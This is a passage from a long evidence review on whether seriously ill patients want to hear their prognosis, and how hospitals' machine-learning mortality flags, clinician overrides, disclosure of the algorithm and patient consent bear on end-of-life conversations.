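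Of the 515 Americans who didn't want to discuss their life expectancy, 87.7% also didn't want the doctor to discuss it with their family or friends. Of the 246 respondents in Tokyo, 55% wanted to hear the diagnosis and prognosis before their family did, a third wanted to hear them together with their family, and only 26 people wanted the doctor to tell the family first.

The Tokyo respondents were more flexible about who should decide. About a quarter would have let a doctor withhold the information, and about a third would have let their family do so. Most people who hadn't asked for immediate, full information would also have accepted a doctor's decision to give it. These answers date from 2002, when attitudes in Japan were already changing. Miyata and colleagues cite newspaper polls in which the share of people who wanted to know about their own cancer rose from 59% in 1989 to 76% in 2000.

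In some countries, doctors routinely tell relatives first. *Ethical Dilemmas Among Oncology Nurses in China* reports that 43.7% of 373 nurses gave families the full prognosis and 20.1% gave it to patients. According to *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, doctors in northern China usually followed a family's request not to tell the patient. One doctor would ask the patient to sit out of earshot. In *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, Chinese relatives described deciding together what to reveal and then telling the patient themselves.

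The custom of not discussing cancer with patients is weak evidence of what patients want. In an Iranian study, *Communication with cancer patients*, 81 of 127 caregivers said nobody had talked with the patient about the cancer. Most participants said they would want to know if they were the patient.

Patients' wish to know their prognosis may differ somewhat between cultures. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* cites a systematic review in which Asian patients were less keen than Western patients to discuss life expectancy. But people within a country also differ a great deal. *What Is a Good Death in South Asia* describes a Pakistani study in which nearly a quarter of dialysis patients did not think it very important to know their prognosis. A similar share of Dutch patients declined a life-expectancy estimate, although the questions were different. A doctor who guessed a patient's preference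 from their nationality would often be wrong.

Parents of children with cancer have a stronger claim to decide, but they don't always agree with their children. Christianson, Reeves and colleagues interviewed 20 oncologists, 40 parents and 25 patients aged 12 to 25 for *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists* (2025). Nearly all the patients and parents wanted to know the prognosis. Those who didn't said they trusted the doctors, preferred to take each day as it came or wanted to protect their state of mind.

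Most patients and parents thought the doctor should ask how much they wanted to hear before giving a prognosis. Yet most parents and oncologists thought the doctor should share it even if a family hadn't asked for it or didn't want it. A doctor can't fully do both, because there is little point in asking for a preference and then ignoring it.

In *Differences in Patient and Parent Preferences for Prognostic Communication Across Disease Milestones*, Kentor, Mehler and colleagues (2025) found that parents of living patients advised oncologists to consider leaving the young person out of conversations about prognosis. The young people rarely agreed, and bereaved parents did not give this advice.

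### Changes of mind

A group's preferences can look stable over time. *Prognostic disclosures over time* (2017) followed 156 parents of children with cancer for a year. At diagnosis, 87% wanted as much detail as possible about the prognosis, and a year later 84% did. Fewer than 5% at any point wanted less information than they were getting, while about a quarter wanted more.

But the total can stay steady even when individual patients change their minds in both directions. *Changing preferences for information and participation in the last phase of life* describes repeated interviews with 67 people newly diagnosed with advanced lung cancer. Within four months, half had changed how much they wanted to know about palliative care and end-of-life decisions. If a clinic records at the first visit that a patient prefers not to know, that record could therefore be out of date by the time a model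 flags the patient.

Van der Velden and colleagues recommend repeatedly asking patients how much they want to know "right now", but some people would find even this unwelcome. Among the older Americans who didn't want to discuss life expectancy, about 60% also thought the doctor shouldn't offer to discuss it, even though the patient could say no. This group made up more than a third of everyone surveyed.

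This is a serious objection to asking, but the Americans were answering about an imagined patient, and many were fairly healthy. Participants in *Navigating prognostic uncertainty with H.O.P.E*, a study of older people with kidney disease, recommended that clinicians ask patients whether they want to know and how much. Staying silent can also deprive patients of a conversation they want. In *A Strategy to Prepare Primary Care Clinicians for Discussing Stopping Cancer Screening*, several adults over 75 said they wouldn't feel comfortable raising their life expectancy but would appreciate it if their doctor did.

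### An illustration with 100 flagged patients

In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 patients, and 60 of them die within a year, as on Stanford's medical wards. As in the Dutch survey, 31% don't want to know their one-year risk, and they are as likely to die as the others. A doctor tells all 100 that they will probably die within the year.

| | Die within the year | Survive the year | Total |
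|---|---|---|---|
| Want the estimate | 41 | 28 | 69 |
| Don't want it | 19 | 12 | 31 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

About 19 patients would get an unwanted warning that came true, and about 12 would get one that turned out to be false. Those 12 would spend a year with the dread they had tried to avoid, even though they would not die when predicted.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the Stanford patients had many different illnesses while the Dutch patients all had advanced cancer. Preferences may also be related to survival, since patients who feel well decline the estimate more often and may be more likely to survive. If 20% of those who die and 45% of those who survive did not want the estimate, 12 true warnings and 18 false ones would be unwanted.

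Patients who decline the estimate could instead be more likely to die, because patients on later lines of treatment decline it more often and probably have a higher risk of death. If 44% of those who die and 22% of those who survive don't want the estimate, there would be 26 true and 9 false unwanted warnings. These percentages come from the highest and lowest groups in the Dutch survey, so the real numbers would probably be less extreme.

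The doctor might instead give the estimate only to patients who seemed to want it. A doctor who judged this as accurately as the Dutch doctors would spare about 16 of the 31 patients who don't want the estimate, but would also withhold it from about 30 of the 69 who do.

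## Follow-up studies of patients who were told

Patients with advanced cancer who remember a doctor estimating how long they might live have more realistic expectations than other patients, and most studies don't find them more anxious or depressed. But hardly any of the people who heard an estimate preferred not to know, so these findings are less reassuring for patients who do.

*The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies. The largest followed 590 American patients whose cancer had spread and had grown despite chemotherapy. They joined between 2002 and 2008, and half of those whose survival is known lived less than five and a half months after their first interview. Interviewers asked patients whether their doctors had talked about how much time they had left, and whether they would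 want to hear this if the doctor knew. 71% said they would, but only 17.6% recalled an estimate.

| | Recalled an estimate | Recalled none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to know | 93 | 326 | 419 |
| Did not say they wanted to know | 11 | 160 | 171 |
| Total | 104 | 486 | 590 |

The researchers published the totals and the figure of 326, and the other figures come from subtraction. At most 11 people, under 2% of the sample, recalled an estimate they didn't want. Even if all 11 had been badly hurt by it, the average for the 104 would barely have changed.

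Even the count of 11 is uncertain, because the interviewers asked both questions on the same day. A patient who had dreaded an estimate but was later glad to have it would have counted as wanting to know.

A model's flag could change which patients hear an estimate. Without a flag, a doctor may wait until the patient asks or seems ready. A doctor with a list of flagged patients has a reason to raise the subject with all of them, including people like the 160 who neither wanted an estimate nor recalled receiving one.

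### Understanding the prognosis

There is fairly good evidence that disclosure improves understanding. In the American cohort, patients who recalled a doctor's estimate expected to live a median of 12 months, compared with 48 months for the others. Only 9.5% of them overestimated their survival by more than five years, compared with 35.5% of the others. They were still optimistic, since the median estimate they recalled was six months.

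These figures cover only the 299 patients who were willing to guess how long they would live. The other 291 probably included many of the people who most wanted to avoid the subject.

Doctors may also talk more openly with patients who already suspect the truth, which would produce the same pattern. *Discussions of life expectancy and changes in illness understanding* (2016) partly addresses this problem by comparing patients' understanding before and after a visit about scan results. Among the 178 patients, understanding improved in those who reported a recent discussion of prognosis but didn't change in those who reported only an earlier discussion or none.

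Deliberate attempts to improve patients' understanding of their prognosis have been less successful. Dong, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, reviewed 13 studies with 1,780 patients. Seven found no improvement, five found some, and one found improvement only in patients with pancreatic cancer. Ten of the 13 had a high risk of bias.

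Two of the trials are relevant to patients who are reluctant to hear a prognosis. In one, 186 Americans with colorectal or pancreatic cancer could receive booklets and videos about chemotherapy, with optional information on life expectancy. Patients' estimates of their own life expectancy didn't change overall, perhaps partly because some chose not to look at that information. In the other, nurses in China assessed whether patients were ready to plan before helping them, their families and their doctors talk about prognosis. Among 460 patients, those in the group with the nurses were more likely to understand their prognosis accurately. The trial had a high risk of bias, but it suggests that staff can check readiness first and still leave patients better informed on average.

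### Anxiety and depression

Patients in the American cohort who recalled an estimate were sadder on average than the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age, cancer type and other characteristics. Anxiety didn't differ reliably either. The study was too small to rule out much higher odds of major depression among patients who recalled an estimate. The plausible range ran from 17% lower than among the others to about four times as high.

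The other studies in the review by van der Velden and colleagues mostly found no difference in mood, or better mood after disclosure. One study of 86 men had mixed results. Men who reported full discussions of life expectancy were less depressed. But among men whose oncologist reported a full discussion, those who expected to die sooner were more anxious. The study found no such link among men whose oncologist reported a brief discussion or none.

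Hearing bad news is stressful in the moment. In two experiments, healthy women watched a video of a doctor telling a patient that her cancer was incurable, and sensors picked up signs of stress. In one experiment, the women's skin conductance, a measure of arousal, fell faster if the doctor then promised support.

In another video experiment, people who usually avoid information did not react worse to survival figures than others did. Instead, people who usually seek out detail became more anxious and uncertain. These results may not apply well to real patients, since watching someone else receive bad news is much easier for an avoidant person than receiving it, and about half of the 104 women in the experiment had never had breast cancer. A general habit of avoiding information is also different from a decision about one's own prognosis, and the Dutch survey found no reliable link between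 the two.

Studies of what patients know, rather than what doctors told them, are less reassuring. *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients* surveyed 201 people in palliative care in Chile. About half knew that their cancer was incurable, and they had more distress and depression than the others, even after adjustment. The study surveyed each patient only once, so the knowledge may have caused the distress, or worsening symptoms may have caused both.

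*The associations between prognostic awareness and health-related quality of life* (2023) and *To be aware or not to be aware of the prognosis* (2025) both describe conflicting results in earlier studies of prognostic awareness. Some of the conflict may come from how the studies measured awareness. *Assessment Tools to Examine Illness Understanding in Patients with Advanced Cancer* found that eight trials measured it in six different ways.

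*Domains of prognostic awareness, quality of life, and psychological distress*, a study of 632 patients, separates understanding a life-limiting illness from coping with it emotionally. This seems right, since an estimate gives patients knowledge without making them able to cope with it, and two patients who know the same thing can cope very differently.

A doctor's follow-up after giving a prognosis may matter as much as the estimate. According to *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication*, some patients felt supported by doctors who disclosed a prognosis, while others felt abandoned and betrayed because the doctor never contacted them again. Hospital wards carry this risk because a doctor who acts on a model's flag there may never see the patient after discharge.

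### A trial of the conversation guide

The best randomised evidence on distress comes from the Serious Illness Care Program, which trains clinicians to use the Ariadne Labs guide and reminds them to have the conversation. *Effect of the Serious Illness Care Program in Outpatient Oncology* (2019) reports a cluster trial with 91 clinicians and 278 patients with advanced cancer. The clinicians chose patients by asking themselves whether they would be surprised if the person died within a year. Of the 39 clinicians who received a reminder, 34 had at least one conversation, and the median conversation lasted 19 minutes.

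| Moderate or severe symptoms | Usual care | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at 14 weeks | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| Anxiety at 24 weeks | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Depression at 14 weeks | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Depression at 24 weeks | 17.8% | 12.5% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant, though the first only just. The numbers are small, and even if every patient had answered at 14 weeks, the anxiety result would amount to about 15 people with usual care and 7 with the programme. These were also secondary outcomes in a trial whose two main outcomes showed no difference, a point missing from the title of Dana-Farber's *New study on serious illness care program underscores significant benefit*. Still, the fall in anxiety lasted 24 weeks, and nothing in the results suggests that the conversations made patients more distressed on average.

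The trial tested a conversation that patients could limit, so its result isn't evidence that hearing a prognosis reduces anxiety. The guide has clinicians ask how much the patient wants to know, so a patient who wanted no estimate could have the conversation without one. The programme also included an introductory letter, which gave patients some warning, as The Hospitalist's *Outcomes aside, patients deserve the conversation* explains. A hospital that sends its doctors a flag but doesn't train them to ask how much patients want to know can't count on the same result.

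The trial may also have missed the most reluctant patients, as only 45.8% of those eligible took part.

### Treatment that matches patients' wishes

The trial's main outcomes were peacefulness at the end of life and whether care matched the patient's goals. To measure the second, the researchers asked patients to choose the goals that mattered to them, and later asked caregivers whether those goals had been met. They could evaluate the main outcomes for only 64 of the 278 patients. *The Serious Illness Care Program in Oncology* notes that the evaluation depended on survey answers from patients near death or from their relatives, who had other concerns.

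With 64 patients, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The measure is also indirect. A goal can go unmet because of the illness rather than the treatment, and a relative may not know what the patient would have said at the end.

*Effect of the serious illness care program on health care utilization*, by Paladino, Koritsanszky and colleagues, reports on treatment near death in the same trial. About half of the patients in each group had some form of aggressive care, with no reliable difference between the groups. At Penn, by contrast, late chemotherapy fell. Neither result shows whether patients got the treatment they wanted.

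The usual argument for telling patients their prognosis is that it lets them make informed choices, yet van der Velden and colleagues found very few studies of treatment decisions in their review. Better understanding could well lead to treatment that fits a patient's wishes more closely, but for now the case for telling patients rests mostly on the improvement in understanding itself.

### Patients who declined an estimate

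One study in the review did group patients by how much information they wanted. Doctors in Austria asked 50 people with advanced lung cancer what they wanted to hear, then gave them cure rates, cure rates with life expectancy, or neither. Patients who asked for figures were more distressed afterward than those who declined them. The two groups didn't differ reliably in anxiety, confusion or satisfaction.

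This could mean that declining the figures protected people, and some patients describe it that way. One person interviewed for *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer* "didn't want to delve too deeply into the subject matter", and the researchers interpret such limits as emotional self-protection. But people who feel calmer may have less reason to ask, and in the Dutch survey the patients who declined were slightly less anxious to begin with. The study was small, and van der Velden and colleagues rated its quality as low.

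Every patient in the Austrian study got what they had asked for, so the study can't show what would have happened if a doctor had given figures to someone who declined them. A mortality model's flag might make that mistake more likely. After their Dutch survey, van der Velden and colleagues suggested that future research examine how disclosure affects patients who prefer not to know.

A direct experiment would mean giving some patients a prognosis against their wishes, and few ethics boards would allow it. Researchers could instead randomise whether clinics ask patients how much they want to know before acting on a model's flag, then compare the patients' distress. They could also follow up people who say they heard an estimate they hadn't wanted. The American cohort contained at most 11 such people among 590, so finding enough of them would take a very large study or a deliberate search.

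### Talking about wishes without an estimate

The usual proposal for patients who want no estimate is to ask about their wishes without telling them how long they may live. Many patients seem to have had conversations like this. In the American cohort, 37% had discussed the care they would want near the end of life, about twice the share who recalled an estimate. More than half of those who had discussed their wishes therefore recalled no estimate, although some may have heard one and forgotten it.

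People may not need a survival estimate to be willing to plan their care. In a Japanese experiment, 105 women who had undergone surgery for breast cancer watched a doctor give bad news with or without survival figures. The figures made no reliable difference to how willing the women were to discuss advance care planning. However, the women were imagining themselves as the patient, and their own treatment had been meant to cure them.

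*Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a conversation about values and preferences. The trial enrolled 141 seriously ill people aged 50 or over from three Boston emergency departments. In one group, a nurse talked with each patient by video for about 15 minutes, recorded their values and the care they would want, and shared this with their regular doctors if the patient agreed. The published description of the conversation doesn't mention an estimate of survival.

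The main outcome was how ready patients felt to talk with their doctor about the care they would want if they were very sick. After a month, the average was 3.4 out of 5 for patients who had talked with a nurse and 3.3 for the others. By six months both groups had reached 3.7, so being asked about planning repeatedly may also have made patients feel more ready. But doctors had recorded the wishes of 31.4% of the patients who talked with a nurse, compared with 12.7% of the others, not counting the nurses' own notes.

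So a short conversation about values can lead to more planning later. The trial didn't measure anxiety or depression, and it didn't compare the conversation with one that included a prognosis. The team screened the records of 3,227 people but enrolled only 141, all of whom had agreed to take part.

A British version of the Serious Illness Care Program makes it easier for patients to decline the conversation. *‘It’s given us the opportunity’* describes how clinicians at two hospital sites gave patients an information sheet and invited them to discuss their expectations, wishes and hopes at their next appointment. Patients could decline, and they had time to decide, which patients on a ward rarely have.

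The main problem with leaving out the prognosis is that people's wishes depend partly on how long they expect to live. In the American cohort, patients who preferred life-prolonging treatment expected to live a median of five years, compared with two years for those who didn't. Of the patients who guessed how long they would live and whose date of death is known, 87% overestimated their survival, and 46% did so by more than two years. A patient who asks for aggressive treatment because she expects to live five more years might choose differently if she expected five months.

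Clinicians can avoid some of this problem by asking conditional questions, such as what the patient would want if she could no longer leave her bed. Her answer doesn't depend on when that happens. Such questions help less with a decision she has to make now, such as whether to start another round of chemotherapy, because the time she would spend on treatment matters more if she has little time left.

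## Interviews and vignette experiments: overriding the prediction and telling the patient

A flagged patient usually hears nothing unless a doctor decides to act on the flag. Parikh and colleagues studied that decision in October 2018, while Penn's model was still in development. Each week for four weeks, they gave 15 clinicians at a community cancer practice a printed list of patients with appointments in the coming week whose predicted risk of dying within six months was at least 30%. The clinicians marked whether a conversation about goals and end-of-life preferences would be appropriate, and they said yes for 100 of the 171 patients they assessed.

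The predicted risk had little to do with the clinicians' choices. It averaged 67% for the patients they thought suitable and 64% for the others, a difference that could well be chance. Everyone on the lists was at high predicted risk, which left less room for a difference, but the clinicians must have been relying mostly on something else. The paper doesn't report their reasons. They might have said no because the patient was doing well, had already had the conversation or would have hated it.

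### How often doctors say no

The clinicians at that practice said no for 42% of the patients they assessed. In St Louis, where doctors picked a reply to a colleague's message, 22% of those who replied chose not to arrange a conversation. In Tennessee, where a doctor had to write back to stop a referral, about 10% did. The patients differed, and a referral takes less of an oncologist's time than a conversation, but the override rate probably still depends a lot on how much work an override takes. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that doctors agree with the software.

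*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* reports a 2022 survey in which 20 primary care doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston judged whether their own patients needed a serious illness conversation. This survey is a better test of agreement because the doctors didn't know which patients the software had flagged. The software combined eight models and rated a patient as high-risk if any of them predicted at least a 50% chance of death within a year. Many of the patients had conditions such as heart failure or dementia, and none were included because of cancer.

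| | Tool: high risk | Tool: low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw a need to talk | 123 | 56 | 179 |
| Doctor saw no need | 22 | 83 | 105 |
| Total | 145 | 139 | 284 |

Doctors saw no need to talk with 105 patients, and the tool rated 83 of them as low-risk. If the doctors had received the tool's flags and kept to their opinions, they would have overridden 22 of the 145 flags, or 15%. The doctors and the tool disagreed more often about patients the tool rated as low-risk, 56 of whom the doctors thought needed a conversation. A clinic that talked only with flagged patients would have missed these 56.

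The paper reports "substantial agreement", with a Gwet's coefficient of 0.640. The counts in the table give only about 0.46, so the published figure is probably too high unless it includes an adjustment the paper doesn't describe. Kappa, the measure used earlier for the Dutch survey, is 0.45. That is moderate agreement, but much higher than the 0.07 between Dutch doctors and their patients on whether the patient wanted to know the one-year risk. Doctors' and software's assessments of who is ill enough for a conversation can roughly match, but this doesn't help identify which patients want a prognosis.

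Only 20 of the 66 doctors took part, and they may have been more interested in these conversations than their colleagues were. Even so, most had held six or fewer in the previous year. Of the 123 patients whom both the doctor and the tool picked out, the doctors thought a conversation was highly feasible for only 36.

### What a prediction changes

In a vignette experiment, researchers describe an invented patient and ask doctors what they would do. For *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues described three such patients, all with advanced lung cancer, to 51 American oncologists. One was a 60-year-old man who had lost 50 pounds in three months and spent most of the day in a chair. A published prognostic index, which the researchers had updated with advice from lung cancer specialists, put his life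 expectancy at four and a half months and the other two patients' at 21 and 35 months.

The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live, and said whether they would discuss advance care planning and refer the patient to palliative care. They then read the same description with a hypothetical algorithm's prediction added in one sentence, and answered again. The prediction was a range of months, a comparison with the doctor's other patients, or both. Each oncologist saw all three formats, one per patient, in random order. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of the index's figure.

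| Prediction the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| None | 54.9% |
| Any format | 75.8% |
| Comparison with other patients | 56.8% |
| Range of months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers built each range around the figure that counted as correct, so a doctor who copied the prediction would have scored as accurate. The experiment mainly shows that many doctors will adopt a figure when they see one, and that a vague comparison barely affects their estimates.

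Seeing a prediction hardly changed the doctors' recommendations. Beforehand, they recommended advance care planning in 82% of cases and palliative care in 70%. Afterward, they changed about 1% of their answers to each question. Nearly all the doctors had already recommended both for the patient with the worst prognosis, so those answers had almost no room to change. More than half hadn't recommended palliative care for the patient with the best prognosis, but a prediction of about three more years of life would have given them little reason to. The doctors also answered twice in quick succession, and some may have kept their answers the same to be consistent.

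So the experiment doesn't rule out that a surprisingly bad prediction would start a conversation. But it fits the suspicion that Penn's text messages worked mainly as reminders, whatever information came with them.

It also can't show how much harm a wrong prediction would do, because the algorithm was always right. Parikh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays less accurately after seeing wrong AI predictions. If oncologists adopt a wrong survival figure as readily as a right one, the mistake could reach the patient even though the doctor's recommendations stayed the same. For example, a doctor who would have talked with a patient anyway might now tell her she has a few months when she has two years.

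Other evidence suggests that clinicians can defer to such software. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, found that clinicians gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from a clinician in a different profession. A hospital therefore can't assume its doctors will catch the model's mistakes, even if they often ignore its flags.

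### Whose reasons an override records

An override could protect a patient who doesn't want the conversation, but the reasons that doctors give are mostly medical. In the Boston survey, the doctors explained why they saw no need to talk with 19 of the 22 high-risk patients:

- 14 were stable, or fairly robust for their age or illness
- two already had palliative care
- two were no longer the doctor's patients
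- one would have found the conversation too emotionally challenging

Even the last reason was the doctor's judgement, and the paper doesn't mention the patient asking to avoid the subject. The reasons for opting out in Tennessee were similar, and only a few were about how the patient might react.

The vignette study couldn't have shown whether doctors respect a patient's wishes either, because its descriptions included weight loss, smoking and tumour mutations but nothing about what the patients wanted to know. Researchers could easily add a sentence in which the patient says she doesn't want to know how long she has, and then test whether a grim prediction makes doctors more likely to tell her. This would be much cheaper than a trial and wouldn't expose any real patient to unwanted news.

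Clinicians often talk about overriding a prediction in terms of their own freedom to do so. In interviews from 2024 and 2025, 15 doctors and nurse practitioners in British Columbia discussed how mortality prediction models might affect end-of-life care. Several thought each clinician should choose whether to use one, and one thought a clinician with a moral objection shouldn't have to take part. But some of them also said the decision should depend on the patient.

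Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 cancer doctors, nurses and social workers about a planned model to predict death within six months. A nurse practitioner described a man with a very limited prognosis whose vascular surgeon wanted to amputate. The nurse practitioner thought an alert might lead a surgeon to call the oncologist first, although the surgeon could also dismiss it as irrelevant. Such a call could spare a dying patient a pointless operation, but the alert would also give the prediction to a surgeon who had never discussed the future with the patient.

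A doctor who disagrees with a mortality flag has fewer options than one who disagrees with software about a treatment, because explaining the disagreement would reveal the prediction to the patient. Andrew Hantel of Dana-Farber led a survey of 204 American oncologists, described in McKnight's Senior Living. The most common response, given by 37%, was that they would present both options and let the patient decide if an AI model chose a different treatment from theirs.

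Hospitals could at least make the overrides more informative by giving the form two boxes, one for "the patient has told me they don't want this conversation" and another for "I think it would upset the patient". Only the first should stop other staff from raising the subject, and it should be dated, since patients can change their minds within months. If the second were ticked, colleagues would know to be careful but wouldn't mistake a doctor's guess for the patient's decision.

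### Silence about the algorithm

Robbins (2020) reported in *An experiment in end-of-life care* that in the programmes at Stanford and Penn, an AI's role in prompting end-of-life conversations "almost never gets brought up" with patients. Wang, a Stanford physician, explained that it would be "very, very devastating" for patients to hear that a computer had predicted they could die within a year.

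Ron Li, one of the leaders of Stanford's programme, told Robbins that the percentage was hidden from staff partly because he doubted clinicians could interpret it properly. If trained staff would struggle with the figure, most patients would too. That is a reasonable argument for not telling patients the figure, but a weaker one for hiding the model's existence from them.

Later that month, the health news outlet STAT, which had published that article, reported on hospital AI more broadly. Clinicians and hospital leaders worried that mentioning the software would take time from matters the patient could act on. They also pointed out that a doctor makes the decision, using many sources of information that nobody lists for the patient. Karyn Baum, a Minnesota internist leading the introduction of software that helps plan when patients go home, said she wouldn't mention it, just as she wouldn't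 tell a patient that an X-ray had decided they were ready to leave.

Baum's comparison makes sense for discharge planning but works less well for a mortality prediction, because patients know when they have had an X-ray, can refuse it, and generally expect to hear the result. Baum thought the software too minor to mention to patients, whereas Wang thought the prediction too upsetting. Both could be right about their own systems, but a hospital can't justify withholding the same prediction on both grounds.

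Other doctors saw a risk in not telling patients. Justin Sanders, a palliative care physician in Boston, told STAT that patients would find out anyway, partly from news stories, and that this could undermine trust. The reporters couldn't find any patient who had learned afterward that undisclosed AI had guided their care, so they couldn't report how such a patient reacted.

Clinicians in the orthopaedics department at Parkland Hospital in Dallas did explain their tool, which predicted whether a patient would die in the next 48 hours, and asked patients to agree to its use. This shows that asking is possible, though the danger there was more immediate and the tool's purpose may have been easier to explain. STAT doesn't report how many patients refused.

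There is little recent evidence about what doctors tell patients. WBUR's radio series *Smarter health* (2022) reported that Stanford had run its model on more than 11,000 hospital patients and let the attending physician decide whether to mention the algorithm. The Tennessee nurses' script, published in 2025, left out the score. Nobody seems to have counted how often doctors tell patients about a flag, though a hospital that already audits its conversations could do so fairly easily.

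The WBUR programme also gave an example of how a doctor could turn a model's flag into a prognosis without mentioning the software. In the example, the model flags an invented patient called Helen, a restaurant manager in her early forties, after a severe infection. The presenter illustrated the conversation guide with a doctor telling Helen, "I am worried that your time may be as short as one year." If the doctor took the one-year period from the flag, they would be presenting the model's prediction as their own judgement, and Helen would not know to ask how often the model was wrong.

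### Permission for research, for the score and for the result

A patient can agree to take part in a study without agreeing to be scored or to hear the result. Much of the disagreement about consent comes from treating these permissions as one.

The review board classed the 2018 survey at the Penn practice as quality improvement and, as in the later trials, waived research consent. A hospital that uses a model without studying it may never need research consent. Officials at two other health systems told STAT that they did not tell patients about software that predicted hospital admission or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) because the software was part of hospital operations.

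Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, told STAT that there is no widespread agreement on where hospital operations end and research begins. She would have hospitals apply to a review board, then either get patients' consent or justify waiving it. Even with a justified waiver, a hospital still wouldn't know whether its patients want a score or want to be told about it.

Some hospitals believe that patients consent to the score by being admitted. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, questioned this on WBUR, asking whether a patient would have "a legitimate gripe" if they discovered that the model had run without their knowledge and that every later doctor had seen the result on their chart. The presenter objected that doctors rarely say which tests they will run on a blood sample. Cohen agreed but said that patients feel differently about AI, and that this may create a stronger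 duty to ask.

His answer has some support from doctors. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 81% of the oncologists in Hantel's survey supported patient consent when doctors use an AI model for treatment decisions. But recommending a drug is a bigger step than suggesting a conversation, so support for consent to a mortality model could be lower. The Hastings Center's *Understanding a Patient's AI Medical Journey* describes a paper that calls for patients to know how AI is used in their care, including in triage. Telling patients is less demanding than getting their permission, since a hospital could do it without collecting everyone's signature.

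The clinicians in British Columbia disagreed about whether the software needs separate consent. Most thought patients should give informed consent, which would include hearing about possible harms. A few pointed out that clinicians already use other prediction tools without asking patients. Some thought consent should apply to sharing the result rather than to using the model. One clinician wanted consent at least until there was longer-term evidence about the effects.

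Those who wanted consent only for the result have a good case, because unwanted news is probably more likely to hurt patients than a calculation they never hear about. Canadian trainee doctors took a similar view in *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, where one said that knowing how much time is left "has to be the patient's choice". But the calculation can still affect a patient who never hears about it. One of the British Columbia clinicians worried that a prediction of three months could lead staff to withhold a treatment. Asking for consent only before sharing the result wouldn't prevent that, but patients who knew about the score could at least ask about it.

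### Interviews with patients and relatives

Most of the patients interviewed wanted to know that a model was in use, but some didn't want its figures. Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models*, interviewed 15 patients with metastatic cancer, five relatives and ten oncologists at one health system. They showed participants a real report about another, anonymous patient, with a predicted survival curve and the factors that had most affected it.

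Every patient and doctor who finished the interview wanted the option of using the model. The patients wanted to know whether it was part of their own care. Some reacted badly to seeing a median survival prediction (the time by which half of similar patients are expected to have died), even though the prediction wasn't about them.

Patients generally said they would trust the results completely if their own doctor presented them. This is worrying because a patient who trusts a prediction completely may plan her life around it, and the doctors in the same study had doubts about the model's accuracy. The study's findings leave out anyone who didn't finish the interview, which may include the people who found the report hardest to look at.

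*Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (Parsons, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 caregivers, 15 neurosurgeons and 13 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The researchers described a model, still in development, that predicts survival and physical functioning from brain scans and other health data.

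| Concern about predicting prognosis | Patients | Caregivers | Neurosurgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of hope | 5 of 13 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 15 |
| Distrust of the model | 5 of 13 | 5 of 14 | 0 of 15 |
| Surgeons relying on it too much | 1 of 13 | 2 of 14 | 5 of 15 |

The difference over hope is large, even for such small groups. It may be partly because the neurosurgeons' interviews lasted half as long as the others, so they had less time to raise concerns. But surgeons may also find it easy to think of a prediction as a tool for planning an operation, while patients and relatives have to live with it afterward. One patient feared that others would give the prediction too much weight and stop treatments that could have helped.

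Some of the distrust was religious. One man said that only God knew how many days he had, and that he wouldn't believe a computer. Another patient wanted to know about treatment and quality of life rather than focus on a number. But one mother had worried that her doctors would soften the truth because she was so upset, and she thought a model might be more straightforward.

One caregiver in the interviews thought that the family wouldn't have put the patient through surgery if they had known how little it would change. A patient who declines all figures may lose the chance to avoid a treatment like that, so a doctor should explain what an operation is likely to achieve even if the patient doesn't want a survival estimate.

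Another caregiver was frightened that doctors might use a prediction without telling the family and then turn out to be wrong: "Then I don't trust the physicians anymore". This is the clearest statement in these interviews of how secrecy could do damage. Families can forgive an ordinary mistake in prognosis because they know doctors can't see the future, but they might see a mistake that came from undisclosed software as deception.

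STAT interviewed four seriously ill patients about AI in their care, and three didn't want their doctor to mention it. One of them, Stacy Hurt, a patient advocate diagnosed with metastatic bowel cancer in 2014, compared the algorithm to survival statistics, which she saw no reason to burden herself with. Dana Deighton, who had advanced oesophageal cancer in 2013, suspected that an algorithm would have made a dire prediction about her and didn't think she would have wanted to hear it. Both women were doing well when interviewed, but patients for whom such a prediction would have been right were less likely to be alive to give an interview.

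Two years later, Hurt told WBUR that she would probably agree to the use of her data if someone explained it at the beginning. She compared it to a friend borrowing her car, which was fine as long as she knew. This is consistent with her earlier statement, since she wanted to know in general how her data were being used but didn't want to hear what the statistics implied for her.

Staff who work with cancer patients have seen similar variety in what patients want to know. A social worker told Krishnamurthy and colleagues that many Chinese immigrant patients wanted to know exactly how long they had left so that they could prepare for their funeral and see relatives. Other clinicians in the same study feared that a prediction would distress people who didn't want a stark reminder of their prognosis. One oncologist said that physical and emotional fatigue can bring patients a natural peace near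 the end, and added, "I don't want to disturb the peace."

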